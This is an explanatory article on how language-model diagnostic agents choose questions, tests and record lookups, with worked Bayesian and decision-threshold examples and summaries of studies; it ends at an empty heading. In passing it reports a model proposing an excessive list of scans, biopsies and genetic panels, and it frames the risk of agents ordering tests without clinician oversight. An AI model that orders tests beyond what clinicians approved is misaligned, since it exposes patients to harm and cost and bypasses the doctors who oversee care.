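# How language-model diagnostic agents choose questions, tests and lookups, and the risks of ordering tests without clinician oversight

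## The diagnostic loop: questions, tests, lookups and stopping

A diagnostic agent is a language model, together with any software around it, that gathers information about a patient over several steps and then gives a diagnosis. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces text. Given a full description of a patient, it can name likely diseases in a single reply. An agent starts with much less, often one sentence about what is wrong, and has to obtain the rest. At each step it can ask the patient a question, order a test, look something up, or stop and give a diagnosis. Doctors work in much the same way. This process is usually called sequential diagnosis, meaning that each question or test depends on the answers so far.

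An agent may miss a dangerous disease if it stops too soon, an error known in medicine as premature closure. Further testing adds costs and can injure the patient.

### A short case

This case is invented and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A 45-year-old woman tells a clinic's diagnostic agent that her left calf has been painful and swollen for three days. The agent begins with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions still considered possible, ideally with a probability for each. Here the list is a strained muscle, a skin infection, a burst cyst behind the knee and a blood clot in a deep vein. The clot can be fatal because a piece of it can break off and travel to the lungs, though it is not the most likely of the four.

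So the agent first asks about clot risks, such as recent surgery, days spent in bed or a long flight. She reports none, but says she felt a sharp pull in her calf during a tennis match just before the swelling began. The agent moves the strain up its list and lowers the probability of a clot to, say, 10%.

The agent then orders a D-dimer, a blood test for the fragments that clots leave as the body breaks them down, and the result is negative. Before relying on it, the agent checks her medical record for blood thinners, which can make the test falsely negative, and finds that she takes none. The probability of a clot is now about 1%, and muscle strain is by far the most likely diagnosis. An ultrasound scan of the leg could almost rule out a clot, but the result would very rarely change what anyone did next. The agent stops, gives muscle strain as the diagnosis, and tells her to come back if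 the swelling spreads or she becomes short of breath.

The drop from 10% to 1% depends on the test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. Suppose 1,000 patients like this one take a D-dimer test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. Five of the 100 patients with a clot test negative, as do 450 of the 900 without one. Five of the 455 patients with negative results therefore have a clot, or 1.1%. The 10% is the pretest probability, the chance of disease before the result is known, and the 1.1% is the post-test probability.

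A positive result would have been much less informative. It would have put her among 545 patients of whom 95 have a clot, about 17%, which justifies an ultrasound but is far too low for a diagnosis. The pretest probability matters as much as the test. If hers had been 50%, the same negative result would have left a 9% chance of a clot, and stopping there would have been reckless. The question about surgery and flights took a few seconds, and the answer determined how far the agent could trust the blood test.

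People are not very good at these estimates. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) used five primary-care cases that 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had already worked through. The clinicians' estimates of pretest and post-test probability varied much more than those of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o1-preview. The newer o1-preview was modestly closer than GPT-4 to the reference values overall, and clearly closer in the case about reduced blood flow to the heart. Five cases are a small basis for any general claim about how well models estimate probability.

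### What each action costs

Asking a question mostly takes time, but a test can be a much greater burden. Gorry (1967), in *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, lists risk to the patient, discomfort, the time of skilled people, and money. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, add that a complication of a test can cause a new disease, worsen the existing one, or rule out a treatment.

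Unlike a question or a test, a lookup retrieves existing information from medical references or the patient's record, so it adds no new observation of the patient. It can still overturn a diagnosis. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes a hospital patient with a clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing, but the AI model picked out a history of lupus in the patient's file. Lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, turned out to be the explanation.

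Stopping is an action too, and in most simulations it is the only one that the agent cannot take back.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own answers the text it receives and then stops. It becomes an agent when it is given a prompt that sets the task, a running record of the encounter, a list of permitted actions, and a loop that keeps calling the model until it gives a diagnosis.

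A diagnostic agent's prompt can be very short. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simulation called SDBench and used a prompt of about a dozen lines for its baseline runs. The prompt gave the model the role of diagnostic assistant and separate labels to put around test orders, questions and the final diagnosis. The model could not mix tests and questions in the same turn. On each turn, the software sends the model the record so far, and the model writes its next action. The software reads the label and passes the request on. In a clinic the answer would come from a patient or a laboratory, but in a simulation it comes from a gatekeeper, a component that holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the agent asks for it. The software adds the reply to the record and calls the model again. Some agents can also search for information,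 and the results go into the same record.

This setup doesn't determine which question or test comes next. The baseline prompt contained no probabilities or prices, and its only guidance on when to stop was to ask for enough information to reach a diagnosis. For everything else, the model relied on what it had learned in training.

### Supplied files and sought information

Most published evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from an easier task, interpreting information that someone else has gathered. The emergency-room experiment in the *Science* paper is probably the best example. Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 patients admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two internal medicine physicians read the same text from the records as they stood at three points in care, and each could list up to five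 diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess the source, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The figures below give the share of cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
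| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage that comes to 51 cases for o1 against 42 and 38 for the physicians. The paper reports significant differences at the first two points and none at admission. The graders agreed only moderately, and two physicians are a small comparison group, but this is a respectable result on real, untidy records. The model is also old. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has replaced it several times since.

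*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the preprint of the study, lists what the records contained at each point. At triage, they included the patient's age and sex, the main complaint, vital signs, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. By the second point, they also included laboratory results, imaging reports and the emergency doctor's written reasoning. At admission, they contained the admitting team's own assessment and plan. So o1 never had to decide whether a scan was worth doing. Clinicians had made those decisions, and the model received the results along with some of the clinicians' conclusions, so part of its rise from 67% to 82% is due to the people who ordered the tests.

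The researchers call the emergency experiment a proof of concept. They note that the model and the doctors both worked from text alone, and that emergency decisions are often about where a patient should go and what to do immediately, with the exact diagnosis coming later. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Michigan Public that o1 would probably have done worse with the file of someone who had spent a month in hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, he said the results do not support companies that want to cut doctors out or minimise their supervision.

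In a part of the same paper that comes closer to test selection, the team gave o1-preview 136 published teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked what it would order next. Two physicians judged the plan correct in 87.5% of cases, helpful in another 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. However, the model had a full case presentation, and the grading scale didn't measure cost or harm. For one patient with low blood phosphate, the model suggested a long list of blood and urine tests, several whole-body scans, genetic panels and possibly a bone biopsy. Peter Brodeur, the paper's co-first author, said in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model might get the top diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm.

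An agent can show other weaknesses when it has to seek information itself. Nori and colleagues argue that giving a model the whole case at once hides any tendency to order tests indiscriminately or fixate on an early hypothesis. Harvard Medical School reported in January 2025 that four models did well on standardised medical tests but worse in conversations that more closely resembled real consultations. A 2026 study from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, released each case in stages. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis once the data were complete, but each failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis.

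That last finding can be consistent with o1's lead at triage, because triage was also where o1 did worst, and the physicians did even worse there. The standards also differ, and a list of five diagnoses can contain the right disease but still be a poor guide to what needs ruling out. An agent depends on its early differential more than a reader of finished files does, because it uses that list to decide what to ask and what to order.

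### Early computer diagnosis

The split between supplied and sought information dates from the start of the field. In a 1959 paper in *Science*, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted described diagnosis as a formal reasoning problem and proposed testing computers on difficult cases. Programs then usually took in the whole medical record at once. *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, a later commentary, attributes this partly to computers running jobs in batches, which meant a program could not stop midway to ask for another finding. In *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (1963), Toronto, Veasy and Warner date the first explicit use of probability theory in diagnosis to their own work of 1961. They applied Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the calf-pain arithmetic above, to heart defects in children and adults.

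Time-sharing computers, which let users interact with a program as it ran, made the sequential version possible. Anthony Gorry built a sequential diagnosis program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with data from Octo Barnett, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) describes the program's three parts: a store of medical knowledge, a function that interprets signs and symptoms, and a function that repeatedly re-evaluates which test to run next. The program stopped when the expected benefit of the best remaining test, measured as reduced risk of misdiagnosis, was less than the test's cost.

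Gorry's thesis describes one run of his program on a bone tumour case. From the initial findings, the program gave the correct tumour type a probability of 31%, second to another type at 42%. One test raised the correct type to 91%. Two more raised it to 92% and then 93%, and the program stopped. It ran the last two tests for such small gains because Gorry had set the penalty for a test at 1 and the penalty for any wrong diagnosis at 100,000, so a test was worth running if it was expected to cut the chance of error by more than one in 100,000. The stopping point depends heavily on such settings. When Gorry made the penalty for missing one tumour far larger than for the rest, the program diagnosed that tumour in all seven simulated cases, although only two had it. It stopped after few tests because it looked only one test ahead, and no single test was expected to make enough difference to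 be worth running.

Across 12 real bone-tumour cases, working step by step gave the same diagnoses as using every finding, but needed an average of 16.7 tests instead of 30. Ten of the 12 diagnoses matched the pathologist's. Gorry conceded that the saving meant little here, because nearly all the findings came from a single X-ray. On nine heart cases, the program used an average of 5.8 tests on top of the seven it began with, out of 33. Its leading diagnosis matched the definitive one in only three cases, and it did no better with all the findings, because the fault lay in its probabilities rather than its choice of tests.

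Those probabilities were the hard part. The simple form of Bayes' theorem assumes that findings are independent given the disease, so it counts two signs with a common cause as separate evidence. Szolovits and Pauker call that assumption "clearly wrong", but accounting for every combination of findings was unmanageable. The heart programs used 57 findings. If each is either present or absent, assuming independence requires 57 probabilities per disease, while covering every combination requires about 10^17. In the 1980s, networks that recorded only the direct links between findings and diseases eased this problem.

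Patients with two diseases were also a problem. If one disease raises the level of a salt in the blood and the other lowers it, the measurement may be normal, and a table that links each disease to an abnormal level will mislead. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, found similar limits in two other kinds of program. In programs built from if-then rules, new rules interfered unpredictably with old ones. Programs that matched patients to stored disease profiles worked poorly for illnesses that changed over time or that doctors had already treated. The programs also took a lot of work to maintain. Borst (1999), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, a commentary on the 1968 paper, estimated that QMR, the largest system for internal medicine, had taken more than 35 person-years of effort.

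A language model avoids most of that labour. Its training text covers more diseases than any team could encode by hand, and it accepts ordinary clinical notes, whereas the older programs required doctors to enter each patient's data in a special vocabulary. But a language model with a dozen-line prompt has no explicit table of probabilities and costs like the one in Gorry's program, which anyone could work through to see why the program had chosen one test over another.

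## Calculating what a question or test is worth

Gorry's program chose tests by weighing probabilities against costs, and newer systems that calculate the worth of a question use much the same arithmetic. The calculation requires the probability of the disease, the accuracy of the test, and a measure of the good or harm each decision would do. In the invented example used throughout this section, a patient has a 20% chance of an infection that a drug can cure, and a blood test for the infection has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

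### From a result to a new probability

Bayes' rule gives the post-test probability. For a positive result it is:

P(disease | positive) = (sensitivity × pretest) / [sensitivity × pretest + (1 − specificity) × (1 − pretest)]

Here the probability of disease after a positive result is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. For a negative result, the formula uses the test's error rate among the sick and its success rate among the healthy, which gives 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or about 2.7%.

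The rule is easier to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. A positive result multiplies the odds by the positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 9 for this test. The new odds are 9 to 4, or 69% again. A negative result multiplies the original odds by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is 1/9, and gives 1 to 36. Further results multiply the odds in the same way if the tests' errors are independent of each other. The rule also works for answers to questions, because a symptom that is more common in people with the disease has a likelihood ratio, just as a test result does.

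### Expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. The formula is H = −Σ p × log₂ p, summed over the possible diagnoses, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certainty has zero. Expected information gain is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after the result:

Expected gain = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

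The patient's 20% probability corresponds to 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A positive result, which has a 26% chance, would leave 0.89 bits, and a negative result would leave 0.18. The weighted average is 0.36 bits, so the test should reduce uncertainty by about 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits.

The positive result increases the uncertainty, because 69% is closer to an even chance than 20% is, but it is still the more useful result for a patient who has the infection. An agent can also become more certain of something false. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) tracked a model's probabilities over 181 cases that the model could diagnose correctly from the complete file. (The main text names the model as GPT-5.5, the appendix as DeepSeek V3.2.) In one condition the model requested findings as it went, and in the other it received findings it had chosen after seeing the whole file. Over the first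 three steps, its probabilities shifted by broadly similar amounts in both conditions, 0.53 and 0.63 on a standard measure of divergence. But the probability of the correct diagnosis rose by 8 percentage points in the first condition and 30 in the second. Entropy did not reliably track movement towards the right answer.

Information gain also gives every disease the same importance. A bit of information that separates two harmless rashes counts as much as one that separates heartburn from a heart attack.

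### The treatment threshold and the value of information

To bring in consequences, let "benefit" be the net good of treating someone who has the disease, and "harm" the net damage of treating someone who does not. At a probability p, treating is better than not treating when:

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

The two sides are equal at p = harm / (harm + benefit). This is the treatment threshold, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. If curing the infection does nine times as much good as a needless course of the drug does harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the ratio is 49 to one, the threshold is 2%. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that there is no agreed way to determine the threshold, and that it varies between patients with the same disease because withholding treatment harms a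 severely ill patient more than a mildly ill one.

The value of information is what the patient can expect to gain from a decision made with the result, compared with the best decision made without it:

Value = Σ P(result) × (value of the best decision after that result) − (value of the best decision now) − cost of the test

If one needless treatment does 1 unit of harm, the 10% threshold implies that treating an infected patient gains 9 units. For 100 such patients with a 20% chance of infection, the best decision without a test is to treat everyone. That gains 180 units from the 20 infected patients and loses 80 on the others, for a total of 100. With the test, a clinician treats only those who test positive, which gains 162 units from 18 infected patients and loses 8 on false positives, for a total of 154. The test is therefore worth 0.54 units per patient before subtracting its cost.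 It spares 72 healthy people the drug and misses two infections.

With the 2% threshold, the clinician should treat whatever the result, because the probability is above 2% after either a positive result (69%) or a negative one (2.7%). The test therefore has no decision value, and any cost or discomfort makes it a net loss. Its expected information gain is still 0.36 bits, because the probabilities haven't changed.

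In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer used this reasoning to define two further thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the clinician should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, it is so likely that the clinician should treat without testing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives both from the treatment threshold and the test's likelihood ratios. For a test with no cost or harm and a 10% treatment threshold, the testing threshold is the pretest probability that a positive result would raise to exactly 10%, and the test-treatment threshold is the one that a negative result would lower to exactly 10%. In the example these are 1.2% and 50%, so testing makes sense for the patient at 20%. With a 2% treatment threshold they drop to 0.2% and 15.5%, and the same patient should be treated without testing. Any cost or harm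 from the test narrows the range in which testing makes sense. If the blood test did 0.3 units of harm, the range for the 10% treatment threshold would shrink to between 4.9% and 33%.

*The threshold model revisited* calls the threshold model one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but says that few clinicians use it at the bedside and that physicians often act above or below the thresholds it prescribes. The model also covers only part of the diagnostic process. According to *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*, Pauker and Kassirer were concerned with a single, often risky investigation after the history and basic tests were complete.

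### Looking more than one test ahead

Valuing tests one at a time can make a diagnostic agent miss a useful combination. At the 2% threshold, the blood test was worth nothing, and a second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would also be worth nothing on its own. But two negative results would lower the probability of infection to 0.3%, well below the threshold. Of 1,000 patients, 650 would test negative twice, and only two of them would have the infection. Leaving those 650 untreated would spare 648 people a needless drug and forgo 98 units of benefit for the other two, a net gain of 0.55 units for each of the 1,000 patients before the cost of testing. An agent that looks only one test ahead would value both tests at zero and stop, as Gorry's program did when he changed its penalties.

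An agent using information gain would have continued here, but that measure has a similar weakness, because some findings mean little without another finding. For example, a normal parathyroid hormone level is reassuring when blood calcium is normal but suspicious when it is high.

The full problem is what mathematicians call a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a hidden state (what is actually wrong with the patient), a set of actions with their costs, the probability of each observation given the state, and rules for how the state changes over time. Since the agent cannot see the state, it acts on its belief, meaning its current probabilities for the possible states. If the disease stays the same during the work-up, the value V of a belief b is the larger of these two quantities:

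- the value of the best final decision at b
- the highest value, over all tests, of −cost + Σ P(result) × V(belief after that result)

V appears on both sides, so the value of a test includes everything the agent might sensibly do afterwards. This is the right definition, but calculating it exactly is rarely possible. Gorry's tumour program had 30 tests, which allow about 17 million ordered sequences of five, before counting the different results each test could give.

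Researchers therefore approximate this calculation. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines preferences over whole sequences of tests but scores one action at a time during training, because hospital records do not show which complete sequences were good. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents CaRDI, a system that searches several steps ahead. CaRDI simulates possible answers to a question, the questions that might follow and the option of stopping at each point, then picks the action with the lowest average loss. The loss gives equal weight to a wrong leading diagnosis and the omission of plausible alternatives, and double weight to severe diseases.

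Zhou and colleagues compared this clinical loss with entropy, keeping the rest of the search the same. Using the clinical loss reduced the final loss by 21.5% and the omission of severe diseases from 39% to 30%. The leading diagnosis was correct about 96% of the time either way, so the improvement came from keeping dangerous alternatives on the list. In a separate comparison of first questions, the two methods left almost identical average entropy, but the clinical loss led to a correct diagnosis 3 percentage points more often. These experiments tested the goal of the search and provide little evidence about how much its depth contributes. They used small language models and simulated patients from the DDXPlus dataset. CaRDI took most of its probabilities from counts in the training data and used the language model only to help set the starting point.

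### Where a language model's probabilities come from

An agent without such counts has to get its probabilities from the language model. The simplest way is to ask for a percentage. The model writes the number as it would write any other text, so its answers may not add up to 100% or obey Bayes' rule.

Another way is repeated sampling, in which the software runs the same prompt many times with some randomness and measures the spread of answers. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, ran GPT-4 100 times on each of the five primary-care cases described earlier. For the pneumonia case, its median pretest estimate was 72%, and half of the answers lay between 69% and 78%. The reference range was 25% to 42%. Clinicians did worse, with a median of 80%, but the error could not be detected from the narrow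 spread of GPT-4's answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model can give the same wrong answer every time if every run shares the same bias from the prompt or lacks the same piece of evidence.

The third source is token probabilities. Before a model writes each token, which is a word or piece of a word, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software can list the candidate diagnoses, read the probability the model assigns to each name as the next piece of text, and scale these probabilities to add up to one. Token probabilities measure how the text is likely to continue, so they depend on wording as well as on medicine, and some commercial models do not expose them.

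### How well the probabilities match reality

Probabilities are calibrated if, among cases given a 70% chance of disease, about 70% turn out to have it. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, for which zero is the best possible score. It sorts predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more cases.

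Early results on hospital patients were poor. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 patients and asked about sepsis, irregular heartbeat and heart failure. Neither the models' stated percentages nor their token probabilities separated patients with a condition from those without it better than chance. The token probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337. A conventional statistical classifier trained on the same data did better on all three conditions. Both language models are now old and were modest for their time.

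On exam questions, newer models' stated confidence seems to match their accuracy much better. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-5 stated an average confidence of 81% and got 83% right, whereas GPT-4o stated 91% and got 78% right. But when the researchers replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time. This matters for a diagnostic agent because its early differential may well lack the right disease.

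A model that is well calibrated on exam questions may not be well calibrated on diagnostic cases. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested a new type of model that returns a probability for each option on a fixed list without writing any text. One of them, Jev, was almost perfectly calibrated on 172 Spanish exam questions. On 52 diagnostic case descriptions, it gave its answers an average probability of 66%, but only 50% were correct. GPT-6 Luna, run in the same mode, was more reliable when confident. When it gave an answer at least 90% probability, it was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 84.6% for Jev, though these figures come from only about 22 and 13 answers, respectively.

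Extra reasoning may not help. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, showed models the findings from each of 1,050 published cases one at a time and read their token probabilities for ten candidate diagnoses. Turning on "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning first, raised calibration error in all seven models tested. The error rose from 31% to 74% for Qwen3.8-27B, but only from 37% to 40% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models also answered much earlier in thinking mode, so part of the increase probably reflects their having less evidence when they answered.

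An agent must also revise its estimates as results come in. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, for the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the clinical evidence fixed and changed only an earlier risk estimate in the prompt. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% moved the model's new estimate by 26 points. Some movement is defensible, since nothing in the prompt showed that the number was arbitrary. But when the earlier estimate was the model's own, showing it made the next prediction worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%. Qwen3-8B was barely above chance on this task to begin with, but harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones in all eight models compared, and the larger models were not consistently better.

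*Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* (Heston and Hwang, 2026) is the most direct recent test of how well a language model estimates pretest probability. The revised Geneva score is a validated rule that adds up points for risk factors and signs to rate the chance of a clot in the lungs. Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced the points exactly in all 20 attempts. The model then rated all 384 possible patient profiles as low, intermediate or high risk. It agreed with the score 42% of the time when the prompt listed absent findings one by one, and 63% when the prompt listed only the findings present. With the first wording, it rated 24% of the score's high-risk profiles as low risk. The score is itself an estimate, so these figures do not show how many real patients the model would misjudge. But a calculation of a test's value that starts from such a rating would depend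 on how the notes are phrased.

None of these studies compares a current frontier model's probabilities with outcomes in a typical mix of patients, which is the evidence an agent's designer would most want.

### What an overconfident estimate does to the choice of test

Suppose the true probability of the infection is 20%, the treatment threshold is 10%, and the blood test is almost free. The table shows what an agent would calculate if its model supplied a different pretest probability.

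| Pretest probability used | After a positive | After a negative | Expected information gain | Value of the test | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 0.02 bits | 0 | No test, no treatment |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% | 0.36 bits | 0.54 units | Test, treat if positive |
| 60% | 93% | 14% | 0.51 bits | 0 | Treat without testing |

An agent that starts with a 60% probability of infection treats all 80 uninfected patients in every 100, when the test would have spared 72 of them. One that starts at 1% leaves all 20 infected patients untreated. The agent that starts at 60% also overestimates how informative the test is, so it would be more likely to order the test if it maximises information gain, but would skip it if it maximises the value of information.

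The error can also make an agent pick the wrong test. In this example, the agent can order either the blood test or a scan that has a sensitivity and specificity of 99% and costs 0.3 units. At the true probability of 20%, the scan is worth 0.47 units after its cost and the blood test is worth 0.54, so an agent that looks one test ahead orders the blood test. At the mistaken estimate of 60%, the blood test seems worthless and the scan seems to be worth 0.04 units, so the same agent orders the scan.

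One response to poor calibration is to hide the probabilities. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a decision-support system for clinics with few resources. The system had a calibration error of 0.275, and its estimates were least reliable for critical conditions. Its designers chose to show clinicians a ranked list with severity labels and to treat the probabilities as relative. This avoids showing clinicians inaccurate percentages, but a ranking is not enough to decide whether a test is worth ordering, because the infection could rank first at either 20% or 60%, and the right action would be different.

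## Choosing questions for the patient

A diagnostic agent can choose tests from a laboratory's fixed list, but it has to write its own questions. It also relies on patients for the answers, and patients forget, misunderstand and sometimes withhold information. Most research on choosing questions avoids this second problem by using simulated patients, which answer from a written record.

### Telling a model to ask

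Simply allowing language models to ask questions made them less accurate in a 2024 study, *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024). *MediQ* turned exam questions about patients into short consultations. The model under test started with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, while a second model held the full record and played the patient. On each turn, the first model could ask a question or pick one of the listed answers. On average, accuracy was 11.3% lower in relative terms than when the same models answered immediately from the same opening facts. On one exam set, GPT-3.5 scored 45.6% without questions, 42.2% when it could ask them, and 55.8% with the full record.

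In most cases the models asked no questions. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or wanted details that the record did not contain. After the researchers deleted the repeated questions and rewrote the dialogue as a paragraph, GPT-3.5 did 2.3 points better than with no questions. Its questions had obtained useful information, but it used that information poorly when it was presented as a conversation.

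Models did better when deciding whether to ask a question was a separate step from writing it. In the best version, the model rated its confidence on a five-point scale and gave its reasons. The software averaged three such ratings and let the model answer only if the average was above a set level. With this method, GPT-3.5 scored 50.2%, roughly halfway to its score with the full record.

### Scoring each question before asking it

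A more deliberate method is to have the model write several candidate questions, estimate how informative each would be, and ask the best one. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a clear version of this. They tested it on the game of 20 Questions and on people's taste in films, with no medical cases. Applied to a patient, it would work like this:

1. The model lists possible diagnoses. The software discards any that conflict with an earlier answer and gives the rest equal probability.
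2. The model writes several multiple-choice questions meant to divide the list roughly evenly.
3. For each question, the software supposes each diagnosis in turn to be true and reads from the model's token probabilities how likely each answer would be.
4. The software calculates the expected information gain of each question and asks the one with the highest.
5. It adds the answer to the record and starts again.

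The calculation in step 4 is a rearranged form of the formula in the previous section. It takes the current uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the average uncertainty that would remain if the diagnosis were known. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely, and a symptom occurs in 90% of patients with one and 10% of patients with the other. The uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit now and would be 0.47 bits if the diagnosis were known, so the question is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about the diagnosis. If half of the patients with either disease feel tired, the answer to a question about tiredness also has 1 bit of uncertainty, but the question provides no information because knowing the diagnosis would not make the answer easier to predict. A method that considers only how uncertain the answer is would rate the two questions equally.

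The table gives GPT-4o's success rate at 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each category.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the next question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reasoned in writing first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Took the most even split of the candidates | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Removing the consistency check in step 1 cut success on animals from 93% to 25%, because models tend to keep proposing candidates that earlier answers have ruled out. The explicit calculation also mattered. When GPT-4o instead used its own judgement to pick the most informative candidate question, it succeeded 70% of the time.

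It is unclear how much of this would apply to patients. Few symptoms are present in every case of a disease, whereas an animal either has fur or does not. Assigning equal probabilities suits a guessing game, but in a clinic it would mean treating a brain tumour as just as likely as a tension headache. One wrong answer from a patient could also rule out the right diagnosis.

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to diagnosis. Its agent lists five diagnoses with a confidence score for each. It then writes four questions, each meant to favour one of the lower-ranked diagnoses over the leading one, and a fifth to look for diseases missing from the list. For each question, the software prompts the model twice, once as if the patient had said yes and once as if the patient had said no, and gets a new list of diagnoses each time. Half of the question's score depends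 on how much the two answers would reduce entropy. The other half rewards questions whose answers would lead to unrelated kinds of disease, and questions that keep several diagnoses open. After the patient answers, the software updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. The interview ends after ten questions, or sooner if the leading diagnosis passes 97% or is more than 85 percentage points ahead of the next.

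In one example, a 50-year-old man had severe pain low in his chest. A model given a simple prompt to ask questions asked most of its ten questions about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and wrongly diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, then about vomiting and alcohol, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas.

The main experiment used 469 published cases and hid everything except the patient's basic details and main symptom. Llama 3.3-70B got the diagnosis right 5.7 percentage points more often with MedClarify than with the simple prompt, and 26.9 points more often than with no questions. The simple prompt alone therefore raised accuracy by about 21 points, the opposite of the MediQ result. The model is newer, but the procedure also differed. With the simple prompt, the model asked nearly ten questions per case, whereas most MediQ consultations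 contained none.

MedClarify's scoring helped the stronger model less. On the 129 cases taken from MediQ, it raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 33.3% to 41.1%, but GPT-5.1's only from 48.1% to 50.4%, a gain of about three cases.

The simulated patient's hidden information also included laboratory and imaging results, which the patient would give on request. In one published dialogue, the agent asks a man with a painful rash for the result of his cold agglutinin test, a blood test for certain antibodies. Part of the gain thus comes from the results of tests that someone in a clinic would have had to order.

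Another reason to think MedClarify's scoring could improve is that it predicts a new list of diagnoses from a supposed answer, whereas BED-LLM predicts the likely answers from a supposed diagnosis. When Choudhury and colleagues tried the first approach in 20 Questions, GPT-4o's success rate on animals dropped from 93% to 70%. They argue that a model's uncertainty is easier to measure over a few short answers than over a large, complicated set of possibilities, which is what diagnosis usually involves.

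### Looking for evidence against the favourite

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults without an information-gain score. Its main addition is a set of rules about evidence. If a user writes that a pump hums but does not start, and that the valve is probably faulty, the system records the first statement as an observation and the second as a possible cause that still needs evidence. Patients also mix observations with possible causes, for example when they describe chest pain on the stairs and attribute it to heartburn.

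The system begins with an ordinary interview, and the model proposes a diagnosis. The system then uses a separate set of prompts to review the answers against a list of rival diagnoses. Before analysing each answer, it names a finding that would count against the leading diagnosis. If the review and the interview produce different diagnoses, the system next asks about something the two diagnoses predict differently. If they produce the same one, it still looks for a rival it has not yet tested. The review can overturn the interview's diagnosis only by citing a specific observation, which must then pass a separate check.

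The system, using Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 79.2 out of 100 for closeness to the reported fault on 100 repair cases from online forums. The same model scored 72.8 when it asked questions freely and 67.3 when it asked none. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Removing the search for contrary findings lowered the score by 5.2 points, but removing the numerical updates to each cause's plausibility lowered it by only 0.7.

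The authors also added a plausible but wrong guess from the user to ten cases. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and the system adopted the wrong guess in two of the cases. They tested only their own system this way, so the result doesn't show whether the rules about evidence give more protection than ordinary prompting.

### Training on question quality

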